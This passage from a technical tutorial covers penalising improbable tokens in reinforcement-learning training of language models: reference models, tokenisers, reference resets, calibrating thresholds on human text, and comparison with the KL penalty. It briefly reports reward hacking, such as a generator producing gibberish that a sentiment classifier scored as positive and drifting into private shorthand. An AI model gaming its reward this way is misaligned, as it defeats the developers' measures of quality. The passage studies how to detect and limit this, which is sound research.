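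The context also includes the generator's own earlier words. The reference model may give a private term such as "owner-gated" a very low probability the first time it appears, but after several uses the term becomes predictable and may no longer count as unlikely. The penalty therefore discourages introducing shorthand more than continuing to use it. A developer could limit this effect by giving the reference model only the last hundred tokens or so, but then a name introduced earlier than that would get a low probability when it reappeared.

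### When the vocabularies differ

A reference model can process only tokens from its own vocabulary. If the generator uses a different vocabulary, the program decodes the output to text, retokenises the prompt and output with the reference's tokeniser, and scores the resulting tokens. It also has to record where the prompt ends, because the reference's tokeniser may merge the last character of the prompt with the first characters of the output.

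The way a tokeniser splits words can affect the count of unlikely tokens. One tokeniser may treat "velvet" as a single token with a surprisal of 11.5 nats, while another splits it into "vel" with 11.2 nats and "vet" with 0.3. The count is 1 in both cases, because the second piece is easy to predict from the first. But a foreign surname may split into five pieces, three of them unlikely, so one name adds 3 to the count. Grouping the pieces of a word and counting the word at most once would avoid this.

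Average surprisal per token also depends on how many tokens a model divides the text into. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total surprisal of 300 nats, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125 (illustrative numbers). The averages are then 3.0 and 2.4 nats, and the perplexities about 20 and 11, even though both models give the passage the same probability. Per-token figures from GPT-2 and Llama are therefore not directly comparable, although those for two texts scored by Llama are. A threshold and tolerance chosen for one reference model need recalibrating for another.

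Re-tokenising is enough if the penalty is a single number for the whole output. Scoring is harder when a method needs a probability for each of the generator's own tokens, as a per-token KL penalty does. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) addresses this problem for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging common pairs of symbols. The paper's method uses the recursive structure of these merges to calculate one model's probabilities for text in another model's vocabulary. It works whether one vocabulary is a subset of the other or the two are arbitrary. On maths problems, it improved the small model's accuracy by more than 2% over the previous best method.

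Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the translators, the language model and the image-matching model the same vocabulary. This is possible when a developer trains every model from scratch, but rarely when the reference is an existing model. Even with a shared vocabulary, a generator can spell an ordinary word with an unusual sequence of tokens, such as "v" followed by "elvet". If the program passes the token IDs directly to the reference, the reference may assign the word an extremely low probability even though it reads normally. Converting the output to text and back to tokens replaces the unusual sequence with the standard one.

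### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers change the reference model during training. Lambert notes that the reference for a KL penalty can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, and some recent recipes replace it repeatedly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced the reference with the current generator every 400 steps, because a model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and they wanted to balance exploration against stability.

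*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, gives a more specific reason for resetting the reference. As training continued, the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. The developers reset both the reference and the optimiser when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, and one reset restored coding performance after a steep decline. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* also refreshes the reference at fixed intervals, so that the reference keeps up with the generator but still discourages any single large change.

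The cost is a much weaker tie to the original model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show this with a short derivation. With a reference $\pi_0$, a reward $R$ and a KL weight $\beta$, the best possible generator is

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

After a reset, $\pi_1$ takes the place of $\pi_0$, and the next optimum multiplies by the same exponential again. After $k$ periods,

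$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{kR(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is also the optimum for a single run with the original reference and a KL weight of $\beta/k$. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400, with a KL weight of 0.001. If every period had reached its optimum, the effective KL weight against the original reference would have been about 0.00004. This is only a rough guide, because 400 steps may well fall short of the optimum.

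Resets can still produce a better model. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to compare their summaries with reference summaries. The smallest Pythia model had a win rate of 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gained nothing (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without), and a larger Qwen model did worse with resets in a test on general instructions, at 49.2% against 52.8%. Lowering the KL weight did not reproduce the gains, so the formula doesn't fully explain the effect of resets. These comparisons measure overall preference, not whether the language drifted.

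Resetting the reference model has a simpler and mostly harmful effect on a low-probability count. As an illustration, suppose a shorthand token starts with a probability of 0.0001, the generator can use it a few times within the tolerance, and training makes it five times as likely between one reset and the next. The new reference gives it a probability of 0.0005 after the first reset and 0.0025 after the second. With a threshold of 0.001, the token stops counting after the second reset, however strange it still looks to a reader. It would still count if the original model had remained the reference.

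Resets alone can't explain why R1-Zero mixed languages, since its KL weight was very small and its base model was bilingual. For R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward doesn't depend on the reference model, so resets couldn't weaken it. It made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

A developer who wants the benefits of resets can use two references, an updated one for the KL penalty and a frozen one for the count. The frozen reference needs another forward pass for each batch of outputs, but it doesn't have to stay in graphics memory throughout training. DeepSeek's system loads its reference and reward models after the generator has written its responses, and moves them out of graphics memory after scoring.

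## Setting the threshold and the tolerance

After choosing a reference model and its context, the developer has to decide how improbable a token must be before it counts, and how many such tokens an output may contain without penalty. Good human writing is the obvious standard for both, and it contains many tokens that a language model finds unlikely. A model can seldom predict a surname, a price or the words of a quotation. The first word of a text has little context before it, and after a change of topic the earlier text is little help in predicting the next word. Even a plain number can reach a threshold of 0.001, because some tokenisers store three-digit numbers as single tokens, and all thousand may be equally likely.

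*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) points out that once a model has the first token of a name, it can easily predict the rest. A famous full name may therefore add only one to the count of unlikely tokens, even if it spans several tokens.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that human text rarely stays highly probable for several tokens in a row, and suggested that people avoid stating the obvious. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) compared 150 human texts with 150 machine-generated ones. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's 100 most likely predictions 2.41 times as often, and they did so even where GPT-2 predicted the next word with fairly high confidence.

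A penalty with no tolerance also penalises ordinary writing. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of human tokens fall below the threshold, independently of one another. About 64% of 50-token human texts would then contain at least one such token. With a penalty weight of 0.2 per token, the average human text would lose 0.2 in reward. A tolerance of two such tokens would cut that average loss to about 0.02.

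### A calibration procedure

The developer can set both numbers by measuring human text before training begins:

1. Collect human texts of the same genre and length as the outputs, ideally written in answer to similar prompts.
2. Score them with the reference model, using the same context and tokenisation as in training.
3. Plot the surprisals of all the tokens and choose a threshold in the thin tail of the plot. A threshold at the 98th percentile of surprisal marks 2% of human tokens.
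4. Count the marked tokens in each text.
5. Set the tolerance at a chosen quantile of these counts, for example the smallest count that at least 95% of the texts do not exceed.
6. Test both settings on human texts kept aside for the purpose, and on outputs already known to be bad.

The texts should be new to the reference model, because a text it has memorised will have unusually low surprisal. Gehrmann and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing human texts published around the time of GPT-2's release or later.

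The plot alone isn't enough to choose the threshold. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) skipped tokens with a probability below 0.4 in supervised training, which removed 20 to 24% of them. Counting tokens below that cutoff would mostly measure ordinary variety in wording. The CWM rule's cutoff, a probability of about one in a million, marks so few tokens that its developers didn't need a tolerance.

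Developers can use known bad outputs to help choose the threshold and tolerance. Suppose that 8% of the tokens in drifted text fall below the threshold, against 2% in human text (illustrative numbers, again assuming independence). A tolerance of 2 would then catch 77% of drifted 50-token outputs, and a tolerance of 3 would catch 57%. But a tolerance of 2 would also penalise about four times as many human texts, so the developer has to weigh missed drift against wrongly penalised human text. Repeating the comparison at several thresholds shows which one best separates drifted text from human text.

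Calibrating on human text makes the penalty fairly lenient towards a generator that already writes predictably. Wu, Tam and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to score answers to programming tasks. The human answers had an average perplexity of 4.83, and the model's own answers 1.16. For maths problems, the averages were 2.45 and 1.34. The researchers sampled the model's answers at a setting that favours likely tokens and kept only suitable ones, which probably widened the gap. Still, a generator that starts from such a model may drift some way before its count of unlikely tokens reaches a tolerance set from human text.

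If a developer wants an earlier warning, it is probably better to keep the tolerance calibrated on human text and track the generator's average count of unlikely tokens from the first training step. A steady rise would then be visible before any penalty applies. Calibrating on the starting checkpoint's outputs would also give an earlier warning, but it would penalise the generator for writing with as much variety as a person, which seems counterproductive if the aim is natural language.

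### How many human texts are enough

A quantile from a small sample is only an estimate. Conformal prediction, a method for setting cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate, includes a small correction for this. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, applied it to the cutoffs that language models use when they generate text. For a penalty, the developer would sort the counts of $n$ human texts in ascending order and take the one at position

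$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the tolerance, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 200 texts and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 191st count. A new human text from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the tolerance.

The guarantee applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration samples. With 200 calibration texts, the true rate for one particular tolerance could plausibly be between 2% and 8%. With fewer than 19, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no tolerance has the guarantee.

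The theorem assumes that the order of the calibration items carries no information. Neighbouring tokens break this assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues calibrated on tokens, so they repeated their analysis with one token per sentence and got similar results. Calibrating on whole-text counts largely avoids this problem, because tokens within a text can then depend on each other in any way, provided the texts themselves are separate.

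*GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) shows one way to test a quality threshold on human text, although its thresholds don't measure token probability. The paper studies diffusion language models, which generate all the words of a text in parallel. One threshold limits the share of strings that appear in no dictionary to 2.737%, and the other limits repeated four-word sequences to 10.12%. Each is the 95th percentile of a sample of about 1,000 human web documents, cut to the same length as the generated texts. Of the human documents, 90.5% passed both thresholds.

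That is close to the 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. A third independent check at the same level would lower the pass rate to about 86%. A developer who combines a low-probability count with, say, a window score and a repetition check should therefore calibrate the joint pass rate.

Yang and Pan also recalculated the bars on each half of the human sample. The dictionary bar was similar in both halves (2.35% and 2.88%), but the repetition bar was 13.68% in one and 7.07% in the other. The main methods ranked the same under either pair of bars. However, a penalty depends on the bar's actual value, and roughly 500 documents were not enough to estimate the repetition bar reliably. Yang and Pan used the bars to filter finished samples in an evaluation and did not test what happens when a generator trains against them.

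### The binomial estimate and its weakness

If each token in a text of length $T$ independently has a chance $p$ of falling below the threshold, the count follows a binomial distribution, and the share of texts that exceed a tolerance $k$ is

$$P(C > k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{T}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{T-j}.$$

For $T = 50$ and $p = 0.02$, the chances of a count of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 36.4%, 37.2%, 18.6% and 6.1%. About 7.8% of human texts therefore exceed a tolerance of 2, and about 1.8% exceed a tolerance of 3.

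Real texts are unlikely to be this regular. Texts on some subjects contain more names and figures than others, and unlikely tokens may cluster within a text, as in a list of people or a quotation in dialect. The table compares three illustrative cases in which 2% of tokens fall below the threshold, an average of one per 50-token text.

| How the unlikely tokens occur | Texts with more than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
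|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 7.8% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| At a rate of 1% in half the texts and 3% in the others | 10.2% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| In runs of three, with one run per three texts on average | 28% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A developer who trusted the binomial figure would choose a tolerance of 3 and expect to penalise one human text in 56. If the unlikely tokens came in runs of three, the true rate would be one in 22, and raising the tolerance to 5 would not change it.

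Several studies have found clusters in language, but their evidence bears only indirectly on the count of unlikely tokens. *Statistical keyword detection in literary corpora* shows that content words such as "instinct" cluster in certain parts of Darwin's writings, and *On the origin of long-range correlations in texts* (2012) reports bursts of related material in literary texts. But a word that has just appeared is easier to predict, so a cluster of the same word may add only one or two to the count. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) is more directly relevant. It argues that the mean and variance of surprisal miss how unpredictability changes along a text, which helps to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Clustering under a given reference model is easy to measure, so the quantile of actual human counts is a safer guide than the formula.

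### Tolerances for texts of different lengths

A tolerance proportional to length avoids the fixed tolerance's bias against long outputs, but a share that is right for short texts is too generous for long ones, because the random variation in a count grows roughly with the square root of the length. This table uses the binomial model with $p = 0.02$. The last column gives the smallest tolerance that at most 5% of human texts exceed.

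| Length in tokens | Human texts exceeding a fixed tolerance of 3 | Human texts exceeding a tolerance of 6% of length | Calibrated tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3 |
| 200 | 57% | 0.02% | 7 |
| 500 | 99% | Fewer than one in a million | 15 |

At 500 tokens, the proportional tolerance allows 30 unlikely tokens, three times the human average. The calibrated tolerance is 6% of the length at 50 tokens but only 3% at 500. Under the binomial model, it stays close to

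$$k(T) \approx pT + 1.6\sqrt{p(1-p)T}.$$

Clustering enlarges the second term, so measurement is again better than the formula. The developer can sort the human texts into bands of similar length, find the quantile in each band and interpolate between bands. If the tolerance grows with length, a generator can increase it by padding its output.

### Thresholds that loosen where the reference model is uncertain

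Under a fixed threshold, a token's chance of being marked depends heavily on the text before it. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, and a threshold of 0.0003 still allows less common continuations such as "was". After an opening "The", thousands of words are reasonable, and many of them have tiny probabilities. The number of marked tokens at such positions therefore partly reflects how many words could reasonably come next.

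The examples come from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022). Truncation sampling removes unlikely tokens from a model's distribution before the model draws the next one. A penalty can use the same cutoffs to mark unlikely tokens that the generator has already written.

Several of these rules use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is at a position:

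$$H_t = -\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln q(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the reference model's own distribution. Its exponential, $e^{H_t}$, is a perplexity for that single position.

Epsilon sampling, the simplest rule, uses a fixed threshold $\varepsilon$. Hewitt and colleagues then introduced eta sampling, which lowers the threshold when entropy is high:

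$$\eta_t = \min\left(\varepsilon,\; \alpha e^{-H_t}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0009$, $\alpha$ is 0.03, and the threshold starts to fall once a position is as uncertain as a choice among about 33 equally likely tokens. Min-p sampling, which the developers of ZAYA1-8B used against stray gibberish, computes its threshold from only the probability of the most likely token, which it multiplies by a fixed base.

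*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates min-p with a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 0.983, "sunlight" 0.013, "water" 0.001 and "moisture" 0.0005. The table compares this position with a hypothetical open-ended one, where 2,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.0005.

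| Rule | Threshold in the rainbow sentence | Threshold at the open position | Tokens marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | "Moisture", and all 2,000 tokens at the open position |
| Eta, 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.000015 | "Moisture", and none of the 2,000 |
| Min-p, base 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.000025 | "Sunlight", "water" and "moisture", and none of the 2,000 |
| Min-p, base 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.0000005 | "Moisture", and none of the 2,000 |

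Nguyen and colleagues recommend a base between 0.05 and 0.1 for generating text. That range is far too strict for a penalty, since it would mark "sunlight", a good continuation. A sampler that removes a good word still has others to choose from, but a penalty counts against the generator each time it marks a good word. If the developer sets the base equal to the old fixed threshold, min-p can only loosen that threshold, because no probability is greater than 1.

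*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that text seems natural when each word's surprisal is close to the entropy at its position. Its sampler excludes words that are too predictable or too surprising. A penalty needs only the upper limit, so it would mark a token when $s_t - H_t$ exceeds some constant $c$. This is the same as a probability threshold of $e^{-c}e^{-H_t}$, the second term in the eta rule, and $\alpha = 0.03$ corresponds to $c \approx 3.5$ nats. Without the cap at $\varepsilon$, the threshold in the rainbow sentence would rise to about 0.027 and "sunlight" would again count as unlikely.

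### Whether the adaptive rules are worth the trouble

The theoretical case for lowering the threshold at uncertain positions is weaker than the examples suggest. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that a fixed threshold can remove every impossible token if the model's errors stay within a known bound. It describes thresholds that change at each step as heuristics for guessing where those errors are smaller. Hewitt and colleagues guess that models estimate high-entropy distributions better, which they say is probably their most tenuous assumption.

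Ravfogel and colleagues found some support for it. They ran OPT, a family of models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and sorted the positions by entropy. The models were overconfident everywhere, especially where entropy was lowest. At those low-entropy positions, human writers used a wider range of function words than the models predicted.

False alarms can also occur at confident positions, where eta and min-p loosen the threshold little or not at all. A more direct solution is to calibrate each entropy band separately, as Ravfogel and colleagues do. The developer could divide the human tokens into ten bands by the reference model's entropy and set each band's threshold so that 2% of its tokens fall below it. This requires more data, but the developer doesn't need a theory of where the model is reliable.

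In text generation, the adaptive rules have brought only small gains over simpler ones. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. With GPT-2 large, epsilon sampling scored 0.936 on MAUVE and eta sampling scored 0.935. With GPT-2 XL, they scored 0.941 and 0.942. When Ravfogel and colleagues calibrated by entropy band, MAUVE rose from 0.920 to 0.933, but another quality score fell slightly.

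Researchers disagree about whether min-p beats other samplers. Nguyen and colleagues reported better quality and diversity, especially when sampling was more random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings and found a significant advantage in only one of 12 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. In their own runs on school maths problems, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers when each had the same amount of tuning. Min-p's popularity is therefore a poor reason to choose a relative threshold, although the dispute is about sampling and doesn't settle whether such a threshold would mark the right tokens.

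Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, wanted to protect useful rare words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which ordinary training was gradually eliminating. Among low-probability tokens, these words were more probable on average than irrelevant ones such as "cost", so a cutoff could help to separate the two groups. The researchers mainly used a min-p cutoff with a base of 0.02, but a fixed cutoff also worked. They applied it to the generator's own probabilities, and a frozen reference might not separate the words as well. A penalty that applied to "wait" would add to the training pressure against these useful words.

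Some methods recalculate their cutoffs during training. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), for example, selects the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy in each output, so the rule remains active as the generator grows more confident. Recalculating the cutoff for each output would make a count of low-probability tokens useless. If the program always marked the least likely 2% of an output's tokens, clean English and gibberish of the same length would have the same count. The cutoff has to be a quantile calculated from human text scored by the frozen reference, and it has to stay fixed during training.

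An adaptive threshold also lets more odd tokens through at open positions. In the table's open position, the eta rule would leave a token with a probability of 0.00002 unmarked, however strange it looked. This may matter less for isolated gibberish. Where such gibberish appeared in ZAYA1-8B, the three most likely tokens typically had a combined probability of about 0.7. The most likely token therefore had a probability of at least 0.23, and min-p would have lowered the threshold by at most a factor of about four.

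A fixed threshold is a sensible starting point because it is easy to inspect. The developer can list the tokens it marks in human text and check where they occur. If most are first words or other places where many words would fit, an eta rule should leave many of them unmarked, and the developer would then need to recalibrate the tolerance. For example, if the share of marked human tokens fell from 2% to 1%, the binomial tolerance for a 50-token text would drop from 3 to 2.

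## How the penalty compares with the KL penalty used in RLHF

Before adding a penalty on the number of low-probability tokens, a developer should know which kinds of text RLHF's KL penalty already discourages and which it does not.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a generator $\pi$ and a reference model $q$, it is

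$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln q(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The KL divergence is an average over outputs that the generator writes. It is zero if the generator and the reference model give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise. During training, the program multiplies the divergence by a KL weight, $\beta$, and subtracts the product from the task reward.

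There are far too many possible outputs to average over exactly, so the program estimates the divergence from samples. Each token of a sampled output contributes

$$\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and the program adds up these contributions. Lambert, in *Regularization*, gives code for this calculation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model's score usually applies at the end of the output, while each token carries its own part of the KL penalty.

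Suppose the generator writes "velvet" where the reference model gives the word a probability of 0.00001. If the generator gave it a probability of 0.5, the word adds ln(50,000), or 10.8 nats, to the KL estimate. If the generator also gave it 0.00001 and sampled it by chance, it adds nothing. In both cases, the word adds 1 to the low-probability count. The KL penalty therefore targets words that training has made the generator more likely to write, while the count also includes unlikely words sampled by chance.

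Swapping the two models in the formula gives a different KL divergence. The version above, which is the one normally intended in RLHF, is the reverse KL. It is large when the generator often produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The forward KL averages over the reference model's text instead, and is large when the generator assigns too little probability to text the reference model would produce.

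### The part that a likelihood penalty leaves out

Separating the two logarithms splits the KL divergence in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[-\ln q(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{expected reference surprisal}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[-\ln \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{generator's entropy}}.$$

A likelihood penalty, like those in the early work on translation and simplification, keeps the KL penalty's cross-entropy term, which penalises text that is unlikely under the reference model, but drops the entropy term, which rewards variety.

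In this example, a generator chooses between three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, and any token below 0.01 counts as unlikely. The table compares three generators before any task reward. Surprisal, entropy and KL are in nats.

| What the generator does | Expected surprisal | Entropy | KL | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference probabilities | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0 | 0.001 |
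| Always writes the commonest token | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Always writes the rare token | 6.908 | 0 | 6.908 | 1 |

If the generator gives up the reference model's natural variety and always writes the most likely token, a likelihood penalty falls but a KL penalty rises. The count of unlikely tokens hardly changes, because any token above the threshold adds nothing to it. The count therefore doesn't reward variety, but it doesn't push the generator towards the most predictable word either.

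Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) tried both kinds of penalty on melodies in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the reference, and used reinforcement learning to teach the network some rules of music theory. One version added the reference log-probability of each note to the reward, and two others used KL control. In all three, the share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63.3% to almost zero. A fourth version was rewarded only for following the music rules, and its notes ended up about as probable under the reference as notes picked at random from the 38 available.

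Listeners preferred melodies from all three penalised versions to those of the original network. The likelihood version did about as well as the better of the two KL versions, so leaving out the entropy term did no visible harm. However, the likelihood version had learned to make a single fixed choice at each step, so Jaques and colleagues restored some randomness after training by sampling in proportion to the exponentials of the learned values.

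Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the KL penalty to GPT-2. They used it to encourage variety, to keep the generator near the text on which the reward model is reliable, and to keep continuations coherent and on topic, qualities the human raters were not asked to judge.

The researchers also tested the generator without the KL penalty. It continued excerpts from novels and was rewarded for text that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. With no penalty, it gave unrelated excerpts the same continuation, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When the researchers added a bonus for entropy alone, the output was still gibberish, though somewhat more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Under both settings, the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being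 positive. The surprisal part of the KL penalty therefore seems to be what keeps text readable, and counting unlikely tokens is a cruder substitute for that part.

The size of the KL divergence also reveals little about how it is spread across tokens. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL weight during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats per 24-token continuation, or about 0.42 nats per token. A generator that always wrote one token with a reference probability of 0.00001 would exceed that target, since that token alone adds 11.5 nats. At the same rate per token, though, the target for a 1,000-token output would be 417 nats, enough for 36 such tokens if the generator matched the reference everywhere else.

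### The best possible generator

The optimum under a KL penalty, which came up earlier in connection with resets, follows from a short rearrangement. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Since $R(y) = \beta \ln e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

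Dividing the terms $q(y)e^{R(y)/\beta}$ by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is highest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best generator therefore gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

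Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best generator is the posterior. A count penalty adds a second piece of evidence. If $w$ is the penalty weight and $k$ the tolerance, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}\,e^{-w\max(0,\,C(y)-k)/\beta}.$$

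Each unlikely token beyond the tolerance multiplies the output's weight by $e^{-w/\beta}$. With $w = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, that factor is 0.37. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.02 with the same $w$, the factor falls to 0.000045. The same penalty weight is much more severe when the KL penalty is weak, so the developer has to tune the two together.

A very large penalty weight effectively bans outputs that exceed the tolerance. Korbak and colleagues discuss such bans, using the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The forbidden texts get zero probability, and the probabilities of the remaining texts relative to each other stay the same.

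Training may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by reward. After two million training episodes, their generator's reward was significantly below the estimated optimum at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap.

### A choice between three tokens

The rare token in the earlier example now has a task reward of 2, and the other two have 0. With a KL weight of 0.2, the rare token's weight is $0.001 \times e^{2/0.2}$, or about 22.0. The other two tokens' weights equal their reference probabilities, 0.70 and 0.299. The rare token's share is therefore 22.0 / (22.0 + 0.999), or 95.7%.

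With the threshold at 0.01 and no tolerance, a count penalty of 1 lowers the rare token's net reward to 1. Its weight drops to $0.001 \times e^{1/0.2}$, or 0.148, and its share to 12.9%. The table gives the best generator's probabilities under these and other settings.

| Penalty | Token at 0.70 | Token at 0.299 | Token at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, weight 0.2 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 95.7% |
| KL, weight 0.2, and count, weight 1 | 61.0% | 26.1% | 12.9% |
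| Count alone, weight 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Count alone, weight above 2 | Any split | Any split | 0 |
| Likelihood alone, coefficient 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Likelihood alone, coefficient 0.35 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When the count or likelihood penalty is used alone, each output has a fixed net score, so the generator maximises its average score by always writing the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

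With a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2, the likelihood penalty gives the rare token a net score of 2 − 0.2 × 6.91 = 0.62, against −0.07 for the most common token. At 0.35, the scores are −0.42 and −0.12, so the most common token scores higher. The two scores are equal when $\beta$ is $2/\ln(0.70/0.001)$, or about 0.305. At that value, a KL penalty gives each token a probability of about 41%. As the developer changes $\beta$, the KL optimum shifts gradually, while the likelihood optimum jumps from one token to the other.

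The count alone never favours the 0.70 token over the 0.299 token. If the count's weight is above 2, every split of probability between them is equally good, so the generator can keep whatever variety it had at the start, but nothing in the objective protects that variety.

The developer could have reduced the rare token to 12.9% without a count by doubling the KL weight to 0.4, but a higher KL weight weakens the effect of the task reward throughout the output. Suppose two ordinary words elsewhere in the output have equal reference probabilities, but one earns 0.5 more reward. The best generator favours that word by a factor of 12 with a KL weight of 0.2, but only by 3.5 with a weight of 0.4. Adding the count instead leaves the factor at 12. The count is therefore more useful when the developer wants the generator to learn freely from the reward but avoid a small set of very unlikely tokens.

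### Training without a KL penalty

It now matters in practice whether a count works on its own, because many developers have stopped using a KL penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes this trend for 2026. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. When Lambert and his colleagues developed TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, they found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

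Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. This argument is good for answers but weaker for wording, because Sullivan and Koller's proof that outcome-only reward permits drift still applies even when the program that checks the final number is very hard to fool. A penalty on the number of unlikely tokens could limit this drift without restoring the full KL penalty, although the developer would need to load a reference model again.

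The all-or-nothing results describe the extremes towards which a count alone pushes the generator, and a real run may stop long before reaching them. Lambert also reports a finding known as RL's Razor. When many generators could solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the generator's own samples tends to reach one that is close to the starting model in KL, even with no penalty. Some language drift can still occur.

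### What each penalty charges for

The next table shows how much a single sampled token contributes to each penalty, before any weight or tolerance. The probabilities are illustrative, and the threshold is again 0.01.

| Kind of token | Generator's probability | Reference probability | KL estimate | Surprisal | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident text that the reference also likes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
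| A favourite word that the reference finds plausible | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0 |
| One of many reasonable words | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.91 | 0 |
| An odd token drawn by accident | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0 | 11.51 | 1 |
| A learned private shorthand | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 11.41 | 11.51 | 1 |
| A word the generator has come to avoid | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | 0.69 | 0 |

All three penalties discourage the learned shorthand. They differ most where many words are reasonable, such as a surname or the first word of a story. For one of those words, a likelihood penalty is almost 4 nats, while the KL penalty and the count are zero.

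Only the two penalties that use logarithms penalise a generator for favouring a plausible word. If it starts every answer with the same plausible phrase, the KL penalty discourages the habit, but the count does not. However, the KL penalty also adds these small amounts to the large ones. In the three-token example, always writing the most common token adds 0.357 nats, so doing the same at 32 such positions adds about as much as one learned "velvet", and the two cases cannot be told apart from the total. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) changes the balance by weighting each token's KL by how certain the original model's prediction is, but it still sums the results.

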